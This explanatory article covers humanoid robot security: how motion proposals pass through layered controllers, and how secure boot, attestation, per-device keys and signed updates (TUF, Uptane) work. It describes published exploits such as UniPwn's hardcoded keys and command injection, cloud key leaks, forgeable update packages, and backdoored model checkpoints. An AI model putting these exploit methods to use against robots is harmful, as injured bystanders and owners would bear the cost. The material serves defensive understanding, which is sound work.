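# Cybersecurity of humanoid robot software: identity, updates and permission to propose motions

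## What does it mean for robot software to propose a motion?

A humanoid robot has a torso, two arms and usually two legs, and is meant to work in places designed for people, such as hospital wards, warehouses and kitchens. It carries several computers, which run software from many sources. The robot's maker writes the firmware, the low-level code closest to the hardware. Volunteers and companies publish open-source packages, and research groups publish trained models that turn camera images into movement. Securing the robot involves protecting data and accounts, as on an office computer, but also preventing physical injury, because some of this software moves limbs near people.

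Most of these programs propose motions instead of driving the motors directly. A motion proposal is a request for a movement that another part of the robot may still change or reject. How much harm a bad program can do depends largely on what happens to its proposals before they reach the motors.

### From an instruction to the motors

A hospital humanoid might receive the instruction "bring the medicine to the nurse". This example is invented, but every layer in it exists on real robots. The robotics company Figure reports in *Introducing Helix 02* that its humanoid has picked a single pill out of a medicine organizer without human help.

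The top layer is a planner, which splits the instruction into goals: walk to the trolley, pick up the box, walk to the nurse, hand it over. In Helix 02 this layer runs more slowly than the others and passes each goal down as a list of numbers that the next network has learned to interpret. For the delivery, one new goal every several seconds would be enough. The planner is the only layer that handles the whole instruction, so it is the obvious place to refuse a request because of its purpose, for instance when the person asking has no legitimate reason to request the medicine.

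A humanoid's motions can be proposed by a learned policy, a trained model that maps what the robot senses to actions. On recent humanoids this is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot actions. *Humanoid Loco-Manipulation With Discrete VLA Model* (Shao, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports running one on a real Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid that many laboratories use. Every 500 milliseconds, the system takes a camera picture and computes the next second of movement in 30 steps. Each step holds targets for the body and hand joints, plus walking speed, height and turning. The robot carries out about half of each one-second run before the next one replaces it. If the next run arrives late, the robot returns to its previous pose. Proposed motions can also fail without an attack. The robot succeeded in all ten trials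 of grasping an object from a table, but in only eight of ten trials of a second task, called Move Pick.

Robots differ in what the policy passes to the next layer, which affects how easily it can be inspected. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA body controller, also run on a real G1. The VLA above it outputs 78 numbers at a time: 14 hand-joint angles and a 64-number "motion token" for the rest of the body. A checking program can compare an elbow angle with a limit, but it can't check the token until a network decodes it. Training SONIC also produced a second decoder that turns tokens back into a readable motion, which a checker could in principle use. *DiffGR00T* (2026) reviews other humanoid designs, in which the policy passes joint angles or simple walking commands. It also describes SENTINEL, whose policy predicts low-level targets itself, without a separate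 tracking layer. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that industrial models are moving toward the layered arrangement, citing NVIDIA's GR00T releases.

The third layer, the whole-body balance controller, turns the requested poses into joint targets that the robot can reach without falling over. SONIC's controller does this 50 times a second, using the last ten readings of the robot's joints and tilt. Figure's controller runs 1,000 times a second, beneath a policy that issues joint targets 200 times a second. This layer routinely changes proposed motions. In November 2026, the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center released a controller that uses the requested motion as a guide and adjusts posture and footing for heavy loads, pushes and uneven ground, as Zhao reported in *北京人形发布通用全身控制模型* (2026).

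Some controllers also impose a hard bound. In *HumanoidUMI* (2026), again on a real G1, the target angle for each joint is

q_target = q_0 + s · clip(a, −a_max, a_max)

Here q_0 is a fixed reference angle, a is the network's output for that joint, s is a scaling factor, and "clip" limits a to the range ±a_max. Whatever the network outputs, the target stays within s · a_max of the reference angle. But the bound applies to each joint separately, so a set of angles that are all within bounds can still make the robot hit someone in the face.

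The motor controllers come last. They act on each joint like a damped spring, pulling harder the further the joint is from its target and resisting fast movement. In SONIC, a separate process sends them the latest targets 500 times a second. A watchdog stops the robot if any joint turns faster than a set threshold, and the firmware rejects any command whose checksum (a short number computed from the message) does not match. By this point the data contains nothing about a nurse or a box of medicine, so the lower layers can block a movement for being too fast or too far, but not for being part of the wrong errand.

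### Who else can ask for movement

Sources other than the learned policy can also propose motions. SONIC's controller accepts motion from a keyboard, a gamepad, a virtual-reality headset or a network stream, and the team has also driven it with video of a moving person, music and typed requests. All these sources fill the same data structure, and switching between them only changes which stored motion the controller reads. Luo and colleagues call the control loop "source-agnostic". This design is convenient for research, but it means that the balance controller handles a nurse's joystick and a stranger's network stream the same way, so any check on the sender has to happen earlier.

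A person controlling a humanoid robot remotely rarely steers every joint. In HOMIE, a system described in the survey *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026), the operator sets targets for the arms and hands, along with a walking speed, a turning rate and a torso height. A learned controller on the robot then determines how the legs move. An intruder who took over that link would control the arms and hands more or less directly, but the legs only through coarse commands.

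A phone app is another way to access a humanoid robot. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, took apart a production G1 at the security firm Alias Robotics and mapped its software. The app and the robot communicate over Bluetooth and WebRTC, a technology that web browsers use for video calls. The robot runs a main motion service, a program that switches between motion modes, another that estimates the robot's posture, and separate services for the two hands.

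Downloaded skills, which are packages an owner adds so that the robot can do a new task, are another source of movement. A skill may contain a learned policy or just a recording of joint positions. SONIC loads recorded clips from data files at start-up and plays them at 50 frames a second, so even a file with no program code can be a source of movement.

The policy may run on a computer outside the robot. Shao and colleagues ran theirs on a separate machine with a desktop graphics card, which exchanged pictures and movements with the G1 over a network connection and could have been in another building.

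On many robots, programs exchange messages through software called middleware. In ROS 2, the most familiar example, each program consists of one or more "nodes", which publish messages on named topics that other nodes subscribe to. *Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) explains that this pattern is anonymous and many-to-many, and that designers can add policies that define who may communicate about what.

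### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

The checksum on SONIC's motor commands detects damaged messages but not forged ones, because any program can compute a correct checksum for any message. Protecting against forgery requires four more ideas.

A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A robot that has the correct hash for a skill can therefore detect any alteration, but it must get that hash from a trusted source.

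A private key and a public key are a pair of mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key with everyone. Sharing it is safe because no practical computation can derive the private key from the public one.

The publisher of a skill creates a digital signature from the file's hash and the publisher's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who approved the file and that it has not changed since. The signature does not show whether the skill is good or safe, because a publisher can also sign a dangerous one.

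The robot also needs a way to verify whose public key it is using. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named device, person or program. The robot checks the certificate with the issuer's public key and, if necessary, checks the issuer's certificate the same way, until it reaches a key it has held from the start.

### Four separate questions

Suppose the hospital has installed a handover skill from a reputable publisher. The robot is carrying the medicine to the nurse when a visitor in the corridor holds out a hand. The skill proposes to stretch out the arm and open the fingers.

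A proposed motion can pass three of four checks and still result in a robot giving a patient's medicine to a stranger. In this example, the skill's signature is valid, which shows that the file is genuine and that nobody has altered it since its publisher approved it. The robot has established which program is sending the message (authentication), and its rules allow that program to request arm movements (authorization). The motion is also physically safe, since the arm moves slowly, stays within its limits and touches nobody. The proposal fails the remaining check, whether someone asked for this action, because the instruction was to give the medicine to the nurse.

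If the nurse is the one waiting but bends into the arm's path, the same movement is genuine, permitted and requested, but dangerous. A student's skill might perform a flawless handover and still fail the first check because it is unsigned.

Engineers who build one of these checks can easily assume that it covers the next. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a review of 89 studies on humanoid security, recommends checking at every interface between layers who can communicate, what they can send and whether it is within safe bounds, and keeping a record. This advice is sound, but it doesn't include a separate check for whether anybody wanted the action. That question is also the hardest of the four to automate, because answering it requires the instruction, the surroundings and the proposed movement together, and the layers pass these along separately.

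### Who might attack, and what each can touch

Someone within radio range can try to attack the robot through its Bluetooth and Wi-Fi. Many people can get that close to a humanoid. Surve and colleagues call these robots "perimeter-less assets" because strangers can walk right up to them in a hospital or a public building. A person that close can also influence what the robot sees and hears, and the review includes experiments in which researchers slipped commands past voice systems with sounds that people cannot hear. An attacker does not always need to forge anything. In the slowest setting that Shao and colleagues tested, the policy took an average of 477 of the 500 milliseconds allowed, so a little interference on the network link could repeatedly send the robot back to its previous pose.

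A supplier provides chips, firmware or software packages, and can affect whatever its part can affect. If that part is the motor electronics, it may be in the last layer, below every check in the medicine example.

A model publisher has more limited access to the robot. A checkpoint, the saved set of a model's trained parameters, acts only through the movements it proposes. But it proposes movements continually, and it may contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Robot software often depends on more than one publisher. Shao and colleagues at Horizon Robotics, for example, started from another company's vision-language model, trained it on three outside datasets and reused other groups' robot software and body controller.

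Ordinary users can cause harm without breaking into the robot, because they already give it instructions, install skills and pair phones with it. They may do harm on purpose, by mistake or because somebody tricked them. If a robot obeys typed requests for free-form movement, as SONIC's did in demonstrations, a user can ask for nearly anything its body can do.

The maker can usually access everything on the robot because it writes the firmware and sends the updates. On the G1, Mayoral-Vilches found that the update service and the service reporting the robot's state held constant connections to outside servers. The robot was sending out audio, video, spatial and motor data without the owner's explicit consent. Even a well-intentioned maker is a target, because anyone who steals its credentials gains the same access. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026)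 expects attackers to target these credentials, cloud services and update channels. So far, the evidence for this threat comes more from laboratory findings than from incidents. In 2025, Surve and colleagues knew of no major public attack on a humanoid.

Nearly all of these attackers also exist for ordinary servers, but administrators can respond by unplugging the server, losing some service, and investigating at leisure. A humanoid stays upright only because its controllers keep correcting its balance. If someone cuts the power, it falls, possibly onto the patient it was serving. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an emergency stop as a program, a fallback controller that takes over and brings the robot to a stable stance with both feet on the ground. The paper studies this in simulation and on a real G1. The fallback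 can also fail if it takes over from certain positions in mid-movement. An operator who suspects that a humanoid's software is compromised thus depends on part of that software to stop the robot safely.

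## How does a robot prove which machine it is and which software it started?

An operator who suspects that a humanoid's software has been tampered with needs evidence from something an intruder could not change. On a well-designed robot this is a small piece of hardware, and every other proof about the machine depends on it. The version number the robot reports is not enough, because an intruder who replaced the software could also have replaced the program that reports it.

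### Checking software at start-up

Any chain of checks starts with hardware or code that nothing else checks and that all later checks rely on. Engineers call this the root of trust. For example, many robot makers use NVIDIA's Jetson modules, which are small computers with a graphics processor. When a Jetson gets power, its processor first runs the boot ROM, a short program that NVIDIA built into the silicon and that nobody, including the robot's maker, can rewrite.

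The boot ROM must also accept only the robot maker's signatures. To make this possible, the maker permanently stores a hash of its public key in the chip by burning fuses, which are microscopic one-time switches. At every start, the boot ROM reads the next program, the bootloader, from ordinary storage, together with a public key and a signature. It hashes the key and compares the result with the hash in the fuses. If they match, it uses the key to check the bootloader's signature, and it runs the bootloader only if the signature is valid. An attacker can put a different key in storage, but the hash of that key will not match the one in the fuses.

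Secure boot is a start-up process in which each stage runs the next only if the next stage's signature is valid. The bootloader checks the program after it, and the checks continue stage by stage up to the kernel, the core of the operating system.

A new Jetson arrives with the relevant fuses unburned, so secure boot is off until the robot's maker burns them. Makers may hesitate because burning is irreversible, and a maker that loses its signing key can never issue another bootloader for those robots. Laboratories also like to replace the software on robots they buy, which secure boot can prevent.

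The secure boot chain usually ends at the kernel. Walking controllers, downloaded skills and checkpoints are ordinary files that the robot loads later, so a Jetson with correctly working secure boot can still load a tampered policy unless the maker extends the checks to those files. A humanoid also has more than one computer. Unitree's G1 EDU, the version for laboratories and developers, has a Jetson for the buyer's own programs and a separate computer for Unitree's motion control, which secure boot on the Jetson does not protect.

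### A key that stays in its chip

Secure boot happens inside the robot and sends no information to a hospital's server. To identify itself over a network, the robot needs its own private key. The chip either generates this key inside a protected area or derives it from a secret that the factory burned in. Programs on the robot can send a message to the protected area and get a signature back, but no command returns the key. Recent Jetson software can do this with a firmware TPM (trusted platform module), a program that runs in a part of the processor that the normal operating system cannot read.

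This prevents someone who controls the robot for an hour from copying the key and impersonating the robot from a laptop a month later, though they can still make the robot sign messages during that hour.

The factory also records the matching public key, and the maker issues a certificate that ties that key to the robot's serial number. When the robot connects, the server sends it a fresh random number, which the robot signs with its private key. The server checks the signature with the public key in the certificate, and checks the certificate with the maker's public key. Using a new number each time prevents an eavesdropper from recording one valid answer and replaying it later. The certificate doesn't need to be secret, because an impostor who copies it still can't sign the number without the private key.

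All of this works only if the robot and the server each check the other. The G1 shipped with certificate checking turned off in its video-link program, so the robot could not have told the genuine server from an impostor on that connection.

### A signed report of what started

A device key identifies the machine but not its software. For that, many chips keep a running record called a measurement. Before each stage starts, the previous stage hashes it and updates the record:

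m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(next program))

H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. The record returns to a fixed starting value only at a restart, and software can change it only through this formula. A malicious program that starts partway through startup can add entries, but it can't remove the entry the earlier stage made for it. To disguise itself, it would have to find other inputs that lead to the approved value, which a good hash function prevents.

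In remote attestation, the robot sends a signed copy of this record to a server. The server supplies a random number, the chip signs the number together with m, and the server compares m with a list of values for approved releases. Suppose the robot starts last year's firmware, which has a known flaw. Basic secure boot accepts that firmware because the maker signed it, but m does not match the current release, so the hospital can keep the robot off the ward. Every update changes m, so if the list is out of date, the server will reject robots running legitimate new software.

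A related method, DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), builds the measurement into the keys. Each stage receives a secret computed from the previous secret and the hash of the stage's own code:

s_next = F(s_now, H(next program))

Here F is a one-way function. An altered program gets a different secret and therefore different keys, which don't match the certificates the maker issued for the approved version.

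CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* is an open design for a root of trust that gives a chip an identity, measured boot and attestation. It is meant for data-centre processors, not robots. Because the design is public, outsiders can check it for mistakes, and they have found several.

### One key for every robot

The best-known attack on humanoids worked because the robots lacked individual keys. On 20 September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a set of flaws in the function that connects a new Unitree robot to its owner's Wi-Fi. IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* lists the G1 and H1 humanoids and the four-legged Go2 and B2 as affected. The flaws had not been fixed at the time.

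During set-up, the owner's phone sends the robot a network name and password over Bluetooth. Hackaday's *Unitree humanoid robot exploit looks like a bad one* (2025) explains that the robots encrypted these messages with keys written into the firmware, so anyone who had the keys could send valid messages. The login check only tested whether the sender knew one fixed word. The set-up program then inserted the sender's text into a system command without cleaning it, so an attacker could include instructions that the robot would run. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-35027* traces this last flaw to firmware shared by the four models.

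The attacker gained root access, meaning unrestricted control of the computer. Makris and Finisterre also called the attack wormable, because one infected robot could look for others in Bluetooth range and take them over without anyone's help.

Separate keys would have made that much harder, because a key from one robot would have been useless against the next. They would not have fixed the set-up program, which someone with the owner's phone could still have abused. Secure boot would have rejected any start-up software that the intruder had changed, but only at the next restart. It would not have prevented the break-in, because the vulnerable program was Unitree's own and would have passed any signature check.

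### A key for anyone who asked

Eleven months later, each G1 had its own key, but an attacker could get it by requesting it. *UniBLEed*, published by security researcher Olivier Laflamme on 27 August 2026, describes two ways to get root access on a G1 EDU. One uses a network cable or the robot's own Wi-Fi access point, and the other combines Bluetooth with Unitree's cloud (Laskov, 2026, *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots*). Both require the attacker to be close to the robot.

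The cloud service gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in Unitree account without checking whether the account holder owned the robot, as Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) recounts. The attacker still needed flaws on the robot itself. The robot accepted set-up messages over Bluetooth without pairing, and it had a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes more data than its reserved space can hold and overwrites the memory next to it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, classes the Bluetooth route as missing authentication for a critical function and covers firmware up to version 1.5.2.

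The key was for AES, an encryption method in which both sides use the same secret. Unitree's cloud therefore had a copy, and one missing check exposed it. If Unitree had used a key pair whose private half never left the robot, the cloud would have stored only the public half, which is harmless to leak. The robot would then need another way to recognize its owner's phone, such as recording the phone's public key when somebody standing at the robot presses a button.

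Unitree fixed the flaws in stages. In July 2026, before Laflamme published, it added the ownership check, which stopped people from retrieving keys for robots they didn't own. As of 27 August, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), owners could still retrieve their own robot's key, and no Unitree guidance confirmed which firmware version contained a fix. A former owner who had saved the key would still have a working one, unless Unitree replaces keys when a robot is resold. On 1 September Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0, which reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked it. According to Modern Robotics, Laflamme praised Unitree's security team for responding quickly and received $6,700 in rewards.

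That is a better outcome than UniPwn's. Laflamme calls this attack wormable too, but the test used two robots in one room, so we don't know how far it would spread among G1s in the field.

### Individual certificates, shared permissions

Each Shark robot vacuum used its own certificate to connect to Amazon's cloud, AWS, so the cloud could tell which vacuum was connecting. But the permissions attached to the certificates were far too broad. A researcher known as tokay0 bought two vacuums, extracted the certificate from one and used it to run commands on the other. On models with a camera, this gave access to live video. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) adds that the same access exposed the map of the house and a Wi-Fi password stored as plain text.

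*Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) quotes Edwin Shuttleworth, a tester at the security firm Finite State, calling the vulnerability a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". The cloud correctly identified the vacuum but let it do too much.

Locking the private key in a chip would have helped only a little here. To use the certificate from another computer, tokay0 must also have had its private key, which a protected chip would not have released. But anyone with full control of their own vacuum could have sent the same commands from the vacuum itself. The cloud lacked a rule that each machine may send and receive messages only under its own serial number.

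In 24 hours, tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one AWS region, and about 674,000 of those machines sent a reply associated with the command feature. These counts are of machines observed on the network, not machines that were broken into. Shark's maker, SharkNinja, fixed the problem in its cloud on 20 July 2026, and owners had nothing to install. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* initially reported the flaw as unpatched and added the company's statement a day after the fix.

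The owner of a DJI vacuum wanted to steer it with a game controller. According to IAPP's *Thought for the week*, DJI's servers accepted the vacuum's access token for roughly 7,000 other machines in more than 20 countries, which let the owner see through their cameras and listen through their microphones. DJI has since fixed this.

The mistake in both vacuum cases could also happen with humanoids, because their makers run cloud services that connect to whole fleets. The same carelessly written rule would let anyone with one robot's credentials send motion proposals to all the others.

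Operators also need to prove their identity. Spanish researchers found that anyone on the internal Wi-Fi of Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces, could open its control page without a login, steer the robot and trigger its emergency stop. A modified app could also join a live session unnoticed, alongside the real operator. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, knew of no fix when it published its advisory, Modern Robotics reports. Programs inside many robots also accept messages from each other without checking who sent them, so an intruder who reaches the internal network may not need to defeat any of the start-up checks.

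### Counting the flaws

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched an open database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The security firm VicOne helped build the database. Modern Robotics summarizes the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November.

| Records | Finding | Share |
|---|---|---|
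| 1,134 assessed records of all kinds | 897 allow an attack over a network or from nearby | 79.1% |
| 255 robot records | 167 allow a network attack with no login and no action by the user | 65.5% |
| 255 robot records | 127 have a confirmed fix | 49.8% |
| 255 robot records | 81 could seriously affect physical safety, in the group's own judgement | 31.8% |

Only 8 of the 1,134 recorded flaws required somebody to touch the hardware, so locking a robot in a room at night does little against most of them. The 167 also fit the cases above, where the problems were wireless set-up, permissions and missing logins.

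But these are counts of published flaws, not of robots or attacks. A flaw adds one record whether it affects a single research prototype or a million vacuums. Researchers study the robots they can afford and get hold of, so a cheap, popular robot with a reward programme will collect more records than an expensive one that nobody outside the company has opened. The figures can't show whether Unitree's robots are less secure than other companies' robots, or how likely a given humanoid is to be attacked.

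The number of confirmed fixes also needs careful interpretation, because a flaw without one may still be open, or the manufacturer may have fixed it without saying so. The status of UniBLEed, for example, is unclear because a fixed version exists but the flaw's discoverer has not tested it. In AI software, 90% of flaws have a confirmed fix. Some of the difference from robots may arise because much AI software is open source, so anyone can see a repair.

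Still, there is some reason to distrust robot makers. The security firm IOActive (2026) discusses a paper on flaws in three robots, including a window cleaner whose suction an attacker could switch off from 70 metres away. One of the three makers, Hypershell, replied that it was not pursuing vulnerability reports. When IOActive reported flaws to six robot makers in 2017, four replied, and two promised fixes but never delivered them.

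### What a correct report leaves out

A G1 with perfect attestation would still have passed every check when UniPwn was disclosed, because the flaw was in Unitree's official release and the robot's measurement would have matched that release. Attestation shows which software started, but someone still has to check that software for flaws.

The startup record describes only the software the robot started. If an intruder later changes programs in memory, the record stays the same, and the robot keeps producing valid reports from it until the next restart. Linux can also measure files as it opens them, which would reveal a swapped checkpoint but not a change to a program that is already running.

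Roots of trust can be flawed too. NCC Group (2023) reviewed one, Caliptra, and found a high-risk flaw in the code that verifies firmware. It also found that Caliptra's DICE component, which keeps separate records for different pieces of software, could let changes to one record affect the measurements used for another. A report based on the affected measurements would be wrong even though its signature was valid.

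On 2 December 2026 Anthropic's security researchers reported another flaw in Caliptra, and a patch already exists. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes the search, which used AI models to look for code that does the wrong thing without crashing. The team compared four methods. The simplest, just pointing a model at the code, worked best and found 11 of 21 known older bugs.

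The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-11835* describes a Caliptra flaw that may be the same one. An intruder already on the machine could alter new firmware after Caliptra checked it but before Caliptra used it, silently bypassing secure boot. This flaw was in the ROM, whose code is part of the silicon, so only chips not yet made can include the fix.

Until recently, few people could find design errors in security chips. Intel's *Breaking the Root of Trust* calls hardware flaws among the hardest to discover, because finding them takes specialized knowledge of chip design. None of the flaws that qualified for Intel's rewards in 2024 were in hardware; 84% were in software and the rest in firmware. If a general AI model can now find such errors, both chip makers and attackers will learn of more of them.

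The layer just above the root of trust is no safer. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, an open-source project that most server firmware depends on. NVIDIA builds part of the Jetson's start-up software from EDK II, but Anthropic discusses only servers, and a robot may not include the affected part. Anthropic expects the fix could take months to reach machines in use. Until then, an affected machine will start the old firmware, measure it correctly and sign an accurate report, and it will pass the check as long as the old version stays on the operator's approved list.

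## How does a robot know that an update is genuine?

A fix for a flaw like the one in EDK II reaches a robot as an update, usually sent over a network (an over-the-air, or OTA, update). The program that installs updates can replace the balance controller, the speed limits and every other check between a motion proposal and the motors, so an attacker who gets a false update installed doesn't need to forge motion proposals.

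### Packages that anyone could make

In February 2026 the hacker group Austin Hackers Anonymous, or AHA!, published a flaw in how Unitree packages its updates. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) credits the discovery to Andreas Makris, one of the two researchers behind UniPwn. Unitree encrypted each package and added a checksum made with MD5, an old hash function. But the robot's own update software contained the material needed to work out the encryption key. Anyone who copied that material could unpack a genuine update, change it and repack it, and the robot could not distinguish the altered update from a genuine one.

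Encryption hides a package from people who lack the key, but it doesn't show who made the package. As in UniBLEed, the cipher used a single shared key, so every robot that could open a package also held the key an attacker needed to make one. The MD5 checksum didn't prevent forgery, because a forger can compute it too. Even a perfect hash function would have had this problem, though MD5 is also weak because researchers can construct two different files with the same MD5 value.

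AHA! suggests digital signatures as the remedy. Someone who took the robot apart would then find only a public key, which can't be used to forge update packages.

Unitree's older four-legged Go1 had even less protection. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-45467 Detail* (2025), software versions up to 2022_05_11 relied solely on MD5 to check updates. The robot accepts these updates over Wi-Fi or a network cable.

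A false package could replace a robot's whole operating system, ruin the robot permanently or give an intruder hidden access that survives later updates. The attacker would first have to get the package onto the robot, and when AHA! published, nobody had publicly documented a way to do that without the owner's knowledge. But an owner might install one deliberately, or because a website falsely presented it as an official release.

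It is unclear whether Unitree has fixed this. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442 Detail* describes a flaw that appeared to affect everything Unitree was selling on 26 February 2026, and lists no fix. But NVD last changed the entry on 11 March, so it would not show a later fix. AHA! did not notify Unitree before publishing, citing past hostility to such reports.

The flaw is also awkward to fix, because the update that adds signature checking has to arrive in the old, forgeable format. After that, the robot must refuse the old format, or attackers will keep using it.

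### What one signature leaves open

Even if a maker signs every package with one key and every robot checks the signature, an attacker who controls a hospital's network can still do harm using only genuine packages. In a rollback attack, the attacker offers an old release, such as last year's, whose signature is still valid, and brings back a flaw that the maker has since fixed. In a freeze attack, the attacker answers every request for updates with the same old reply, so the robot does not detect newer releases and keeps running flawed software.

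A mix-and-match attack combines genuine software parts that were not meant to be used together. If a new balance controller sends torque commands in different units from those the old motor firmware uses, the robot may fall over even though both files have valid signatures. Signatures also can't protect the robot from someone who has stolen the signing key, because that person can sign a malicious update.

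The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification that addresses all of these problems. Work on it began in 2009, after the researchers Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF divides the work of the single key among four roles. Each role has its own keys and signs a small file of metadata (information about the updates).

| Role | What its signed file contains | What this helps to prevent |
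|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys for every role, and how many signatures each role needs | Continued use of a stolen key |
| Targets | The hash and size of each update file | Altered or invented updates |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Mixing files from different releases |
| Timestamp | The hash and version number of the newest snapshot file | Freezing the robot on old information |

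A robot leaves the factory with a trusted copy of the root file. When it looks for updates, it first fetches any newer root files, then the timestamp, snapshot and targets files in that order, and finally the update itself. At each stage it checks the signatures and rejects any file that has expired or has a lower version number than the one it already has. The timestamp file identifies the expected snapshot file, the snapshot file identifies the expected targets file, and the targets file contains the hash of the update. If an attacker replaces the snapshot file, the targets file or the update, the replacement won't match the file before it.

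The timestamp key has to stay on a connected server, because an automatic process uses it to sign a fresh file at short intervals. Someone who steals only that key can hide new releases for a while but can't approve any software. Theft of the root keys would do the most damage, so the maker should keep those keys offline, for example on devices in separate safes.

Any role can also require several signatures. If a role has three keys and needs two signatures, and each key has an independent chance p of theft in a given year, the chance that a thief gets enough keys is

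P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, P is about 0.03%, or roughly 1 in 3,400. The maker can also lose one key and still publish updates. But the formula assumes that thefts are independent. Three keys kept on the same laptop can be stolen together, so they are little safer than one.

When a maker replaces a key, it publishes a new root file. The robot accepts version N + 1 only if that file is signed with enough of the keys in version N and enough of the keys in version N + 1. A robot that has been in storage for two years can therefore fetch every root file it missed and check them in order. The older files may have expired, as long as the newest has not.

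TUF cannot stop someone who controls the network from blocking an update. The robot can only detect that its update information has expired and report this. TUF leaves the response to the system's operators. A hospital, for instance, could keep a robot off the wards if its update information is a week out of date.

### Many computers in one body

TUF treats the receiving device as one computer, but a car has dozens from different suppliers, and some are too small to check a long series of signatures. Uptane adapts TUF to cars and other ground vehicles. Its standard also mentions medical devices and drones as possible uses. It doesn't mention humanoids, but they have the same mixture of large and small computers.

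Uptane uses two servers. The Image repository holds all the software the maker has released, and people sign its list of files with offline keys. The Director repository runs automatically and uses an inventory of every vehicle's computers to select what each vehicle should install. It signs its instructions with keys kept online. Each instruction lists a file, its hash and the serial number of the computer that should install it.

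Inside the vehicle, one computer, the Primary, downloads updates for the others, the Secondaries. The Primary must perform full verification, which means checking the metadata from both servers and installing a file only if the two descriptions of it match. A Secondary should do the same if it can. If it lacks the capacity, it may perform partial verification, checking only the Director's list of files.

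All of these checks depend on the robot having the correct date. If an attacker sets its clock back, expired metadata looks current. If the attacker sets it forward, everything looks expired and updates stop. Uptane advises against using GPS as the time source, because attackers can easily imitate its civilian signals.

Uptane protects updates only during delivery. It does not cover malware that a supplier built into an approved package or that an intruder inserted while the maker was compiling it. Stopping such malware requires separate records of how the software was built.

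### One stolen key

A hypothetical humanoid has a main computer, a balance computer and 30 identical motor controllers. The main computer is the Primary, the balance computer performs full verification, and the motor controllers perform partial verification. The list of files on the Image repository needs signatures from two of three keys.

The maker wants to release version 42, which changes the messages between the balance computer and the motors. Two of the three key holders sign the new list. The robot sends the Director a signed report of what its 32 computers are running, and the Director sends back 32 instructions, one for each serial number. The main computer compares these with the Image repository's list, downloads three files (the motor controllers all use the same one) and passes them on.

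If someone steals one of the three keys and signs a harmful version of the balance software, the main computer finds one valid signature where it needs two and rejects the list. Signing twice with the stolen key doesn't help, because each key counts only once. The maker then publishes a new root file that removes the stolen key, leaving the thief with no valid key. Until a robot receives that file, the thief needs only one more key to get the harmful version accepted.

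The motor controllers are the weak point because they never check those three keys. They rely on the Director's list, which is usually signed with a single key kept on a server connected to the internet.

| What the attacker has | Main and balance computers | Motor controllers |
|---|---|---|
| One of the three image keys | Reject the harmful software | Reject it |
| The Director's online keys | Reject new software, but may install genuine files that don't work together | Protected as long as the main computer is honest |
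| The Director's online keys and access to the robot's internal wiring | As above | Install whatever the attacker sends |
| Two image keys and control of both servers | Install whatever the attacker sends | Install whatever the attacker sends |

Adding more keys to the Director would not help. The Director signs automatically, so all the keys would have to be on the same server, and an intruder there could use them all.

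This matters on a humanoid because the motor controllers, though small, are the last layer before movement. Recovery is also harder, because a computer that performs only partial verification has no secure way to replace a key over the network. After a break-in at the Director, Uptane therefore recommends bringing vehicles to a dealer for inspection and a manual update. A humanoid maker would have to send a technician to every robot or have the robots shipped back, which is a good reason to pay for motor controllers that can perform full verification.

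### Updating a machine that can fall

A standing humanoid will fall if its balance computer restarts, and a motor controller usually can't hold its joint while it rewrites its own software. Uptane recommends installing updates only when conditions are safe, such as when a car is parked. The equivalent for a humanoid would be sitting, lying down or hanging from a support frame, with nothing in its hands and enough charge to finish the installation. The robot can download and check the files while it works, and install them later.

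Some updates also have to succeed on every computer or on none. If power fails after 17 of the 30 motor controllers have installed version 42, one leg may be using the new messages while the other uses the old ones. Uptane's advice to makers includes a method called two-phase commit, though Uptane itself doesn't guarantee an all-or-nothing update. The main computer tells every controller to prepare the new software without switching to it. It tells them to switch only after all of them have confirmed, and if any fails, they all keep the old version. Each controller needs room for two versions. The method fails if the main computer breaks down permanently halfway through or if an intruder controls it.

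Larger computers can keep two complete copies of their system. The robot runs copy A while it writes the update to copy B, then restarts from B. SWUpdate, an open-source update program for embedded Linux, recommends a design in which the bootloader counts its attempts to start the new copy. After a set number, it marks the new software as faulty and goes back to the old copy. Peridio's *Two boots to trust an update* (2026) describes a commercial system that combines the two-copy design with TUF, though the company lists an emulated PC as its test machine, not a robot. A small controller without room for a second copy can store a backup of its old software on the Primary before it starts the update.

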